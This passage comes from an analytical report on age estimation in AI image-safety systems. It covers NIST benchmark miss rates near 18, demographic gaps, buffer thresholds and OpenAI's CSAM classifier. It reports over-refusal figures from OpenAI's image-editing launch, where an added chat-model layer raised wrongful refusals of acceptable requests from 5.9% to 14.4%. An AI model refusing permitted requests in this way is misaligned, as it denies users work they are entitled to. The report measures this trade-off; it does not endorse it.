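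Neither system card gives a separate figure for age, and the overall figures can't substitute for one. OpenAI says in both cards that it runs extra evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but it does not publish the results there. If the monitor and the grader both mistake a seventeen-year-old for an adult, and the picture would be acceptable if she were one, the grader would record the image as safe and the missed minor would not lower the reported catch rate.

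### The price of more layers

A system that judges whole requests usually does so in several places, and each check can block something harmless. OpenAI measured how often this happened when it launched image editing in ChatGPT in March 2025. It first tested the checks on prompts and finished images, then added the chat model's own ability to refuse a request before generation began. It measured the share of cases in which the system avoided prohibited output and the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse.

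| Test | Safe outcomes | Correct non-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers trying to break the rules | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Machine-written conversations with the same aim | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Text prompts reflecting real-world use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

In the outside testers' conversations, the extra layer cut unsafe outcomes by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%. It also raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4% of acceptable requests. A request has to pass every layer, so wrongful refusals add up. The chat model refused about 9% of the acceptable requests that the other checks would have allowed.

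The trade-off was less severe on the outside testers' erotic examples alone, where the extra layer raised safe outcomes by 0.008 and lowered correct non-refusals by 0.028. On the real-world prompts, both scores changed by only 0.003.

The high rate of wrongful refusals in the first test is therefore a poor guide to everyday use. It may be a better guide to borderline requests, which people testing a filter tend to write. A 20-year-old who looks 16 and asks for an image of herself in a swimsuit is making such a request, so she has more reason to worry about the 14% than most users. But OpenAI counted wrongful refusals of every kind, so the scores don't show how many came from misjudging age.

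### What remains of the age estimate

Supporters of age gates can reply that a reasoning monitor still estimates age, only less visibly. If a request is acceptable for an adult but forbidden for a child, and everything else about it is clear, the monitor's estimate of the person's age decides the outcome. Stable Diffusion's checker worked the same way for the picture that scored 0.195.

A separate estimator is also easier to test. The operator can run it on people of known age, count how many 16- and 17-year-olds it misses, and move the cut-off if there are too many. A vision-language model's age estimates can change with the wording of the question, so a monitor given a long, misleading request with the picture might estimate a different age for the same face than one given only the picture.

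An operator could combine the approaches by refusing sexualised edits of real people at any age and giving its monitor a separately tested age estimate for the remaining requests. Fewer decisions would then depend on the estimate, and the operator could still measure its errors. But an error of a year or two could still change the result for invented people in sexual scenes and for edits allowed only for adults.

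## How often age estimates are wrong near 18

Even the best software in NIST's public test is off by about two years, on average, for people aged 18 to 24. With the threshold set at 25 to allow for error, the best algorithm in May 2026 let through about 1.7% of 17-year-olds. That threshold also blocks most people in their early twenties. A shop can correct this by asking for ID, but an image generator usually can't.

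### Who enters NIST's test and what it measures

According to NIST, any developer can submit software to its age estimation evaluation for free, up to once every four months. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developers never see and compares the estimates with official records of age. The first report, in May 2024, covered six developers. In the conference slides *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) counted 22 algorithms from 16 developers in ten countries, and NIST's tables from August 2025 list 33 algorithms.

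OpenAI, Google and xAI are not among the developers in those tables. The results therefore measure how well specialised software estimates age from a clear photograph, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok may perform quite differently. The entries are also prototypes, so they may differ from the products that companies sell.

The 2024 test used about 11.5 million photographs, all from US government records.

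| Photographs | Number | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | At US consulates in Mexico, mostly live but sometimes by photographing a print |
| Border crossing | 2.7 million | With a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | After an arrest in the US, mostly facing the camera |
| Immigration application | 1.1 million | In an office, against a plain background and without glasses |

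NIST uses the application photographs for its main results at a chosen cut-off. They show people born in more than 100 countries, and the records give each person's age to the day.

NIST calculates the average error (MAE) separately for different groups and then combines the results. One of its rankings averages 26 figures, covering two sexes and 13 ages, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. For yes/no checks it uses a pass rate, which depends on a person's true age a and the cut-off T:

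pass rate = (people of age a with an estimate of T or more) / (all people of age a)

With a cut-off of 25, the pass rate for 17-year-olds is the share of minors missed, while 21-year-olds who do not pass are wrongly flagged adults. NIST's summary tables average 12 pass rates for each age, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth, so a group with few photographs counts as much as one with many.

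### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2014 the most accurate algorithm had an average error of 4.3 years on the visa photographs. By 2024 the lowest average error on the same photographs was 3.1 years, and five of the six new algorithms were more accurate than the best algorithm from 2014, according to NIST. The next table shows results on application photographs with a cut-off of 25, a check that NIST calls Challenge 25.

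| NIST results from | Algorithm's developer | 17-year-olds who passed | MAE at ages 18–24, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Incode | 4.7% | 3.0 |
| May 2024 | ROC | 10.3% | 3.5 |
| May 2024 | Yoti | 11.0% | 4.1 |
| May 2024 | Dermalog | 13.4% | 3.3 |
| May 2024 | Unissey | 19.1% | 4.0 |
| May 2024 | Neurotechnology | 35.3% | 3.7 |
| August 2025 | Idemia (second entry) | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| August 2025 | Regula | 2.4% | 2.2 |
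| August 2025 | Cognitec | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| May 2026 | Dermalog (latest entry) | 1.7% | – |

The August 2025 rows show the three best developers. The worst algorithm in the same tables let through 52% of 17-year-olds, so an operator can't assume that a given product performs as well as those three.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports the May 2026 figure as 0.017 ± 0.010, the lowest rate in the Challenge 25 test, but does not state the ages. The figure almost certainly refers to 17-year-olds. In the August 2025 tables from Hanaoka and colleagues, Idemia's algorithm had already let through only 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 0.5% of 15-year-olds and 0.8% of 16-year-olds. A rate of 1.7% would not have been a record at those ages, but it would have beaten the 1.9% for 17-year-olds. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation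 benchmark in first appearance* also describes the test as covering people close to 17.

The age range is worth checking whenever a company quotes a result like this. NIST also publishes a weighted average for ages 13 to 17, to illustrate how an analyst might combine the rates. For Idemia's algorithm, the average was 0.3%, about a sixth of its rate at 17.

Dermalog improved a great deal on its 2024 algorithm, which missed 13.4% of 17-year-olds. But the best rate in the whole test barely changed between August 2025 and May 2026. It fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, much less than the margin of error of one percentage point. NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo, so the best rate may have changed since.

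In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms changes with the weight given to each age, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the cut-off.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Yoti's 2024 algorithm had the highest average error of the six algorithms at ages 18 to 24, but it missed 11% of 17-year-olds, compared with 35% for Neurotechnology's, which had a lower average error. An algorithm that often underestimates age can have a high average error and still miss few minors.

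NIST also tests how well software identifies children aged 13 to 16, as a service for that age group might need to. Yoti's new algorithm had the lowest average error for these children, 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Its true positive rate was also the best in the test, but it correctly identified only 57% of them. An average error of nearly two years is large compared with a four-year age band.

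A worked example shows what an average error means for a gate at 18. Suppose an estimator has an MAE of 3 years, overestimates as much as it underestimates, and makes errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the errors spread, is then

σ = MAE × √(π/2) = 3 × 1.253 ≈ 3.8 years

and the chance that a person of true age a gets an estimate of at least T is

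P(pass) = Φ((a − T) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To pass a cut-off of 18, someone who has just turned 17 needs an overestimate of at least one year, or 0.27 standard deviations. That happens 40% of the time. To pass a cut-off of 25 they need an overestimate of eight years, or 2.13 standard deviations, which happens 1.7% of the time. A 21-year-old passes the higher cut-off only if the software overestimates their age by at least four years, so it stops them 86% of the time.

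| True age | Passes at 18 | Passes at 25 | Passes at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 30% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 40% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 18 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 21 | 79% | 14% | 3.1% |
| 25 | 97% | 50% | 21% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 91% | 70% |

With a cut-off of 18, the gate lets through about one in seven 14-year-olds and about half of people on their eighteenth birthday. The table uses exact ages, but most people who call themselves 17 are some months past their seventeenth birthday. Someone aged seventeen and a half would pass 45% of the time with a cut-off of 18 and 2.3% of the time with a cut-off of 25.

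The formula also gives the buffer an operator needs. To let through no more than 1% of people who have just turned 17, the cut-off has to be 2.33 standard deviations above 17. With an MAE of 3 years, the cut-off is 25.7. Halving the MAE to 1.5 years would lower it to 21.4.

### Where real errors differ from the example

Incode's 2024 algorithm had an MAE of 3.0 years at ages 18 to 24, the same as in the example, so its measured pass rates are a fair way to check the arithmetic. The predictions here assume people are, on average, halfway between birthdays.

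| Age | Predicted pass rate at 25 | Incode's measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 17 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 18 | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| 19 | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 11.6% | 17.1% |

The algorithm let through about twice as many 17-year-olds as the example predicts, and nearly three times as many 14-year-olds. An operator who worked out a buffer from the MAE alone would therefore have set it too low.

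Part of the reason is that large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. Regula's algorithm had an MAE of 2.2 years on the application photographs. If its errors had been normal and unbiased, the median error would have been 1.9 years and the standard deviation of the error sizes 1.7 years. The measured values were 1.7 and 2.1 years, so the typical error was slightly smaller than expected but error sizes varied more. This variation matters because a 17-year-old passes a cut-off of 25 only if the algorithm greatly overestimates their age.

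The way NIST averages its results also contributes. The MAE in this comparison pools all the photographs, while the pass rate weights each sex and region equally, so groups for which the software works badly have more influence on the pass rate.

Some algorithms also tend to err in one direction. An unbiased estimator with Neurotechnology's MAE of 3.7 years would let through about 5% of 17-year-olds, but Neurotechnology's algorithm let through 35%. Unusually large errors could hardly explain that gap, so the software must have overestimated the ages of many teenagers. Hanaoka warns in the slides that error distributions can be asymmetric.

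The size of the errors also changes with age. On the visa photographs, the best algorithm was off by an average of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. An MAE that covers all ages may therefore be a poor guide to the errors for teenagers.

Finally, the example treats the error in each estimate as independent, but software can be wrong about the same person in the same direction each time. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,688 frames from a one-minute phone video of a 58-year-old man. The estimates varied by a few years as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses, but an algorithm that put him above or below his true age tended to keep doing so. A 17-year-old whom the software usually takes for 22 will therefore pass a cut-off of 18 nearly every time, rather than 40% of the time, and checking a second photograph won't help much.

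### How people compare

The NIST report doesn't compare algorithms with human judges, so it can't show whether a shop assistant or a content reviewer would do better with the same photographs. MiVOLO outperformed people in most age ranges, but that result doesn't show how many 17-year-olds would be mistaken by people for 18, or for 25.

A sound comparison would give people and software the same pictures of 16- to 21-year-olds with known birth dates, and count how many minors each judged to be adults and how many adults each judged to be minors at the same cut-offs. Without such a comparison, an operator has no good reason to assume that human reviewers would correct the software's mistakes on borderline pictures.

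### What a buffer threshold costs

When Hanaoka and colleagues raised the cut-off from 25 to 28, the share of 17-year-olds who passed Idemia's second algorithm fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. For Neurotechnology's first algorithm, a poorer estimator, the share fell from 35% to 12%, which was still higher than Idemia's at the cut-off of 25.

NIST also measured the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who were wrongly flagged, giving every age equal weight. The last column below shows the share that an error-free estimator would flag at the same cut-off. At a cut-off of 25, for example, it would flag everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages, or 13.0%.

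| Cut-off | Adults wrongly flagged by Idemia's algorithm | Adults wrongly flagged by a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 25.1% | 24.1% |

At every cut-off, Idemia's algorithm wrongly flags within about one percentage point of the share of adults that a perfectly accurate algorithm would, so nearly all of these adults are flagged because of the buffer. More accurate software would not reduce the share much unless the operator also lowered the cut-off. Inaccurate software can look better on this measure. An algorithm from Viante.AI wrongly flagged only 3.6% of adults at a cut-off of 25 because it overestimated the ages of so many young people, but it also let through 37% of 17-year-olds.

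The equal weighting understates how often adults would be wrongly flagged on any service with a young audience. If a third of the adults in uploaded pictures are between 18 and 24, even a perfect estimator with a cut-off of 25 would wrongly flag that third.

### When there is no ID to ask for

A buffer works well if a flag leads to a second check. Rijo lists the usual checks as document scans, credit cards, mobile network records and digital identity wallets. A wrongly flagged 21-year-old loses a minute or two and some privacy, but can still use the service.

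Early results that NIST presented at an industry summit in 2024 suggested that, with effective thresholds, age estimation could be about as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*. That is plausible for a shop or website that uses an age buffer and a second check, but not for software that has to sort people at 18 by itself.

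An image generator that checks uploads is often in that position, because the person in the picture isn't there to show a document. Suppose it receives 100 pictures of people who have just turned 17 and 100 of people who have just turned 21, and the software makes the same errors as in the worked example.

| | Missed minors | Wrongly flagged adults | Wrongly flagged adults who can show ID |
|---|---|---|---|
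| Shop, cut-off 25 | 2 | 86 | Most |
| Image generator, cut-off 25 | 2 | 86 | Few or none |
| Image generator, cut-off 18 | 40 | 21 | Few or none |

In the shop, the 86 adults have to wait at the till, but the image generator would refuse their edits, or apply stricter limits if the company follows Sora 2's later approach. Lowering the cut-off from 25 to 18 would spare 65 of them but let through 38 more minors. An operator that considers a missed minor much worse than a refusal may still prefer 25, but it would then have to defend permanently refusing most pictures of 21-year-olds.

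If the company asks the uploader how old the person is, someone who wants to misuse a picture of a 17-year-old can say she is 21.

Comparing a new picture with an older one of the same person at a known age can also improve an estimate. In NIST's tests, adding the older picture reduced the average error of Idemia's first algorithm from 3.02 to 1.99 years, and that of Yoti's second from 3.00 to 2.61, according to Hanaoka. A website that has already verified a customer could keep such a picture if the customer agreed. An image generator would rarely have an older picture of a stranger, and collecting such pictures would mean identifying people, which age estimation is supposed to avoid.

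## Differences by sex, race, region and image quality

In NIST's August 2025 tables, Regula's age estimator wrongly put 2.4% of 17-year-olds at or over the cut-off age of 25. The rate was 7% for girls born in East Africa and zero for boys born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms NIST tested have similar gaps, and they usually make this error more often with girls and with 17-year-olds from Africa.

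### Gaps by sex and region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues compared 33 algorithms on immigration application photographs of 14- to 17-year-olds. With a cut-off age of 25, all but three (Daon's algorithm and both of Neurotechnology's) missed a larger share of girls than of boys. Yoti's latest entry missed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. The girls and boys differed in their mix of ages, which could distort the comparison, but the gap also appears among 17-year-olds alone.

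The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds missed by seven of the algorithms, again with a cut-off of 25.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second entry) | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Cognitec | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
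| Yoti (third entry) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics (second entry) | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Dermalog (second entry) | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology (first entry) | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

The larger rates have margins of error of two to five percentage points, so Regula's 7% and Cognitec's 8% are effectively the same. The difference between 17% and 2% for Innovatrics is too large to be due to chance.

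The group most likely to be missed depends on the product. Dermalog's second algorithm missed nearly a third of Eastern European girls, a group that most of the other algorithms handled fairly well. For boys, NIST also gives results for West Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia. Of the 33 algorithms, 23 missed West African boys more often than boys from any of the other five regions. Neurotechnology's first algorithm missed 84% of West African boys.

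NIST's records don't include ethnicity, so region of birth serves as a proxy. The proxy is rough because a region such as West Africa contains many ethnic groups. Hanaoka and colleagues decided against sorting the photographs by skin tone, partly because an estimator may also respond to brows, cheekbones and jaws. The six regions leave out the Americas and Western Europe, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the software would treat, for example, a Black teenager from Chicago.

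Differences between groups look smaller in mean absolute error (MAE) than in miss rates. For people aged 14 to 30, the lowest MAE in Hanaoka's April 2025 slides was 1.8 years, for Eastern European men, and the highest was 3.3 years, for East African women. Innovatrics had the lowest overall MAE at the time, but its algorithm missed 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 1% of those born in Eastern Europe.

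### Why the direction of an error matters

Two groups can have the same MAE but need opposite remedies. Suppose an estimator overestimates ages in group A by an average of 2 years and underestimates ages in group B by the same amount. If errors in each group are normally distributed around that group's average with a standard deviation of 3 years, the MAE is 2.9 years for both groups.

| | Group A (overestimated) | Group B (underestimated) |
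|---|---|---|
| Missed minors among people who have just turned 17, cut-off 18 | 63% | 16% |
| Wrongly flagged adults among people who have just turned 21, cut-off 18 | 5% | 37% |
| Missed minors among people who have just turned 17, cut-off 25 | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| Wrongly flagged adults among people who have just turned 21, cut-off 25 | 75% | 98% |

With a cut-off of 18, most of group A's 17-year-olds lose the protection meant for minors, while more than a third of group B's 21-year-olds face restrictions meant for minors. With a buffer threshold, few 17-year-olds in either group pass as adults, but those in group A are still about 50 times as likely to pass as those in group B. Judged by MAE alone, the software would appear to treat the two groups equally.

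An operator therefore has to check how often the software wrongly flags adults and how often it misses minors in each group. In May 2026, Biometric Update reported that a new algorithm from Entrust wrongly flagged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, and presented these rates as among the lowest yet. The low rate for women could mean that the estimates are accurate, or that the algorithm overestimates young women's ages, in which case it would also miss more girls. The article doesn't give the miss rate for girls, so either explanation is possible.

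### Have newer algorithms narrowed the gaps?

By August 2025, 11 developers had entered more than one algorithm. Nine of them missed a smaller share of 17-year-olds with their latest entry than with their first. NIST measures inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same miss rate and 1 when all the misses fall on one group. The coefficient for the six groups in the first table rose for eight of the 11 developers.

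| Developer, first entry → latest entry | Average miss rate at 17 | Highest of the six groups | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 35.3% → 16.9% | 76% → 37% | 0.46 → 0.41 |
| Yoti | 11.0% → 6.7% | 19% → 12% | 0.53 → 0.56 |
| Ondato | 10.8% → 7.8% | 23% → 16% | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| ROC | 10.3% → 6.8% | 18% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| Dermalog | 13.4% → 15.2% | 31% → 31% | 0.41 → 0.45 |

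Ondato and ROC both did worst on East African girls. Their latest entries missed fewer of these girls, but their miss rates fell proportionally more for most other groups. Yoti's first entry did worst on Eastern European girls, and its miss rate for them later fell from 19% to 5%. Its rate for East Asian girls fell only from 14% to 12%, so they became the group it missed most often. For a girl in any of these groups, the fall in her risk of being missed surely matters more than the rise in the coefficient. Still, a developer could report a large average improvement that came mostly from groups the software already handled well.

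The 2026 entries reduced average error for some of the groups with the largest errors. ROC's February algorithm had the lowest MAE of any entry so far for West African women (2.9 years), West African men (2.5 years) and South Asian women (2.5 years), according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Innovatrics brought its MAE below 3.5 years for East African men and women, and Cognitec reduced its error for East African women. Biometric Update concluded that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

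Those figures are average errors, so they don't show how many East African girls still pass as adults. But Dermalog's latest entry missed about 1.7% of 17-year-olds overall. If NIST still averages the same 12 groups, no group's miss rate can have been above about 20% (12 × 1.7%), even if every miss fell on that group. Dermalog's second entry missed 31% of Eastern European girls, so the company must have improved on that figure, probably by a wide margin.

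### What a worse photograph does

Of the 33 algorithms, 22 had a higher MAE at ages 18 to 24 on NIST's webcam photographs from border crossings than on the application photographs, nine had a lower MAE and two had the same. The MAE rose from 2.6 to 2.7 years for Idemia's second entry, from 2.2 to 2.6 for Regula and from 3.4 to 5.6 for Jumio. Jumio's algorithm also failed to process 4.3% of the border photographs.

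The two sets show partly different people, which could account for some of the change. But Hanaoka and colleagues found in 2024 that algorithms also did worse on border photographs when the people pictured were the same, and that poorer photographs led to more missed minors. They did not work out how much of the error came from blur, exposure or head angle.

Four of the six algorithms in the 2024 test made larger errors for both men and women when they wore glasses. In the one-minute phone video of a 58-year-old man, thick-rimmed glasses tended to raise the estimates. If they do the same for teenagers, they could push the estimates for some 17-year-olds above a cut-off.

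In January 2026 NIST began to report error by interocular distance, the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils. A larger distance means more facial detail. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quotes Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, as saying that the company's fourth entry had an MAE of 1.71 years on mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30 with 120 to 199 pixels between the eyes. Tombs argues that these mugshots are the NIST images closest to phone selfies. The figure may be a reasonable guide for a selfie check on a white man, but it covers only one range of distances, so it can't show how fast the error grows as faces get smaller. It also leaves out the groups for whom the software tends to work worst.

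### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

In November 2026 OpenAI published results by race for related software. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier that detects possible CSAM, including AI-generated images. It is meant for previously unidentified material, which a database of known images can't catch. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate it, and gave the company controlled access to data from past cases.

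OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has approved. They must have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing and reporting such content, and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop.

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers would see 420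 harmless images instead of 900, but the classifier would miss about as much abuse as before.

Three companies tested the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a share that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualised children. These figures can't be compared directly, because fal's is a precision rate for the highest-confidence flags and SafetyKit's is a recall rate for one type of content.

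The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier covers demographic performance. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other reported racial groups. If the test images resemble those the classifier processes in use, abusive images of Black children would be 2.5 to four times as likely to go undetected (38.7% against 9.7% to 15.5%).

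This serious gap is in detecting abuse, which requires the classifier to recognise both the abuse and the child. The 61.3% figure doesn't separate failures of one from failures of the other. If the software often mistook Black teenagers for adults, that would produce a gap like this, and NIST's high miss rates for West African boys make that explanation plausible. But according to ROOST, OpenAI also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children. Software is unlikely to mistake a toddler for an adult, so something other than misjudged age must cause at least some of the classifier's misses.

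OpenAI could test whether errors in judging age explain the gap by breaking the results down by both race and age. A gap only among older teenagers would suggest that they do, while an equally large gap among six-year-olds would suggest another cause. OpenAI could also run a separate age estimator on the missed images and count how many of the children are classified as adults.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for making the disparity visible and call on it to investigate the causes. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that other developers don't publish model cards for such classifiers, so nobody can tell whether competing tools are better.

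### Possible causes

In 2014, NIST found differences in age estimation by sex and ethnicity but warned that its results did not show why. It named cosmetics and plastic surgery as possible factors but had not studied them.

Scarce training data is the most familiar explanation. A network trained on few photographs of East African girls has little data from which to learn how they age. NIST can't check this because developers submit finished software without their training photographs. Its results do show that a large gap can shrink. Neurotechnology's first algorithm missed 76% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa, and its second missed 12% on the same photographs.

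Poor lighting can hide detail in darker skin, and cameras may expose it badly. This might matter a great deal for snapshots, but probably matters less for the application photographs, which officials took in offices in a standard way. Lighting also does not easily explain why Regula missed 7% of East African girls but only 0.3% of East African boys, since both had the same kind of photograph taken.

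Wrong labels are another possibility. Some countries don't register every birth, so a few of the birth dates in immigration records may be approximate, and NIST would then count an accurate age estimate as an error. But this too should affect boys as well as girls. The racial tags add further uncertainty for OpenAI's classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical features, so people with very different faces can share a tag.

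None of these explains the gap between the sexes well, unless developers had far fewer photographs of girls than of boys. Make-up might explain it. Girls also tend to finish puberty earlier, so some may look older at 17. A network can learn to correct for this average difference, but it is still likely to overestimate the age of a 17-year-old girl who looks 25.

### Would more data or separate thresholds help?

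A new version of an age estimator isn't necessarily fairer than the last, so an operator has to test each one by group. Neurotechnology's second entry improved for East African boys, and its miss rate for West African boys fell from 84% to 10%. But its rate for East Asian boys went from 36% to 37%, which was then the highest of the six groups. Dermalog's second entry was worse than its first for East Asian girls, missing 29% instead of 14%. Developers can reply that the gaps are temporary and that more varied training data will close them. Neurotechnology's improvement partly supports this, but NIST doesn't say what the company changed, so the improvement may not have come from data at all.

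More data is harder to get for an abuse classifier because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI depends on outside bodies for its images. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database to perform differently, so comparing them with OpenAI's might show whether the gap between groups comes from the training data. They also note that publishing results by group reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

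Separate thresholds would equalise the groups' error rates without retraining the software. In the example with two invented groups, an operator could set the threshold at 27 for group A and 23 for group B. In both groups, the software would then miss 0.4% of people who had just turned 17 and wrongly flag 91% of those who had just turned 21. The rates match exactly because the groups differ only in the direction of their average error.

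Separate thresholds can protect minors equally in two groups, but if the errors are more spread out in one group, more of its adults will be wrongly flagged. Suppose the errors average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation of 2 years in the first and 4 in the second. To miss 1% of people who have just turned 17 in each group, the operator needs thresholds of about 21.7 and 26.3 years. The software would then wrongly flag 63% of people who had just turned 21 in the first group and 91% in the second.

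The operator would also have to know which group each person belongs to. A photograph doesn't record where someone was born, so the software would have to guess race or ancestry, and it would apply the wrong cut-off when it guessed wrong. Many people would object to such a system even if it guessed well. With an abuse classifier, a lower threshold for pictures of Black children would catch more abuse, but it would also flag more of their families' innocent photographs.

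A higher cut-off for everyone can narrow the gap between girls and boys without sorting users by sex. When NIST raised the cut-off from 25 to 28, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 missed by Yoti's third entry fell from 5.6% to 1.4%, and the share of boys fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. This reduced the gap from 4.8 percentage points to 1.1. However, the share of adults wrongly flagged rose from 9.2% to 15.2%.

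## Accuracy on everyday photographs, drawings and generated faces

Amazon's commercial face-analysis service identified 86% of the pictures of children in one web collection as under 18, according to Creţu and colleagues. It identified 61% at the same cut-off in a second collection, which Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) labelled by hand for *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. The first collection contains only pictures in which software had already found a face. The second also includes children with their backs to the camera, children half out of the frame, cartoons and statues, so it is probably the better guide to what people upload to an image generator. NIST's posed photographs are likely to be easier to classify than either collection.

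### Ordinary pictures, labelled by hand

Kireev and colleagues started with 2.3 million captioned web pictures from CC3M, a collection published by Google. They used software to find the 42% that showed people, including drawn people and parts of bodies, and took a random sample of 10,000 of those. Two of the researchers labelled every picture in the sample, choosing "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in the picture was under 18, without looking up who the person was. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on a label for nearly every picture, and 1,675 showed a child. Strangers who couldn't discuss the pictures would probably have disagreed more often.

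These labels record apparent age, so a 20-year-old who looks 16 counts as a child here but as an adult in NIST's test. An estimate of 16 would be correct under these labels and an error in NIST's test. A missed minor here is a picture that the researchers judged to show someone under 18 but that the software passed.

Amazon's service, Rekognition, gives an age range for each face it finds. Kireev and colleagues first flagged a picture if the middle of any range was below 18, which caught 61.0% of the children and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the other pictures. Using the bottom of the range instead caught 64.1% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. Raising the cut-off until the software caught 74.9% increased wrong flags 5.5-fold, from 5.1% to about 28%. A buffer threshold can make up for estimates that are too high, but no cut-off could catch more than 84.5% of the children, because Rekognition found no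 face in the remaining pictures of them and so gave no estimate.

Captions helped a little. Given only the captions, the language model DeepSeek-V3 identified 45.9% of the children, and it missed some whose captions mentioned high school students. Flagging a picture if either DeepSeek or Rekognition flagged it raised recall to 75.3%, with 8.2% wrong flags. A service that checks uploads has the user's request instead of a caption, and a user with bad intentions can avoid mentioning the child.

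### What more than 20 detectors caught

Creţu and colleagues ran more than 20 detectors on the same 10,000 pictures. They also labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a larger web collection with rougher captions, and found a child in 237 of them. The table shows the detectors with the highest recall for each kind of input, plus two face-based estimators for comparison.

| Pictures | Detector | Children caught | Pictures without a child wrongly flagged | Precision |
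|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption only: DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image only: LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both: LLaVA and a keyword search | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption only: DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image only: Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both: Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |
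| LAION-Face | Image only: cvut_003 | 75.9% | 1.9% | 84.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image only: MiVOLO, face and body | 59.1% | 1.3% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of these pictures show people, so the ones wrongly flagged are usually of adults. The LAION-Face sample includes only 237 children, so recall on it has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

On CC3M, adding captions and keywords to LLaVA caught about 100 more pictures of children but wrongly flagged about 2,000 more pictures without children. Much of that increase in wrong flags came from a keyword search that also matched parts of words, such as "brat" in "celebration". With another version of LLaVA, matching only whole words cut the wrong flags from 32.4% to 15.6% and lowered recall only from 94.0% to 92.1%.

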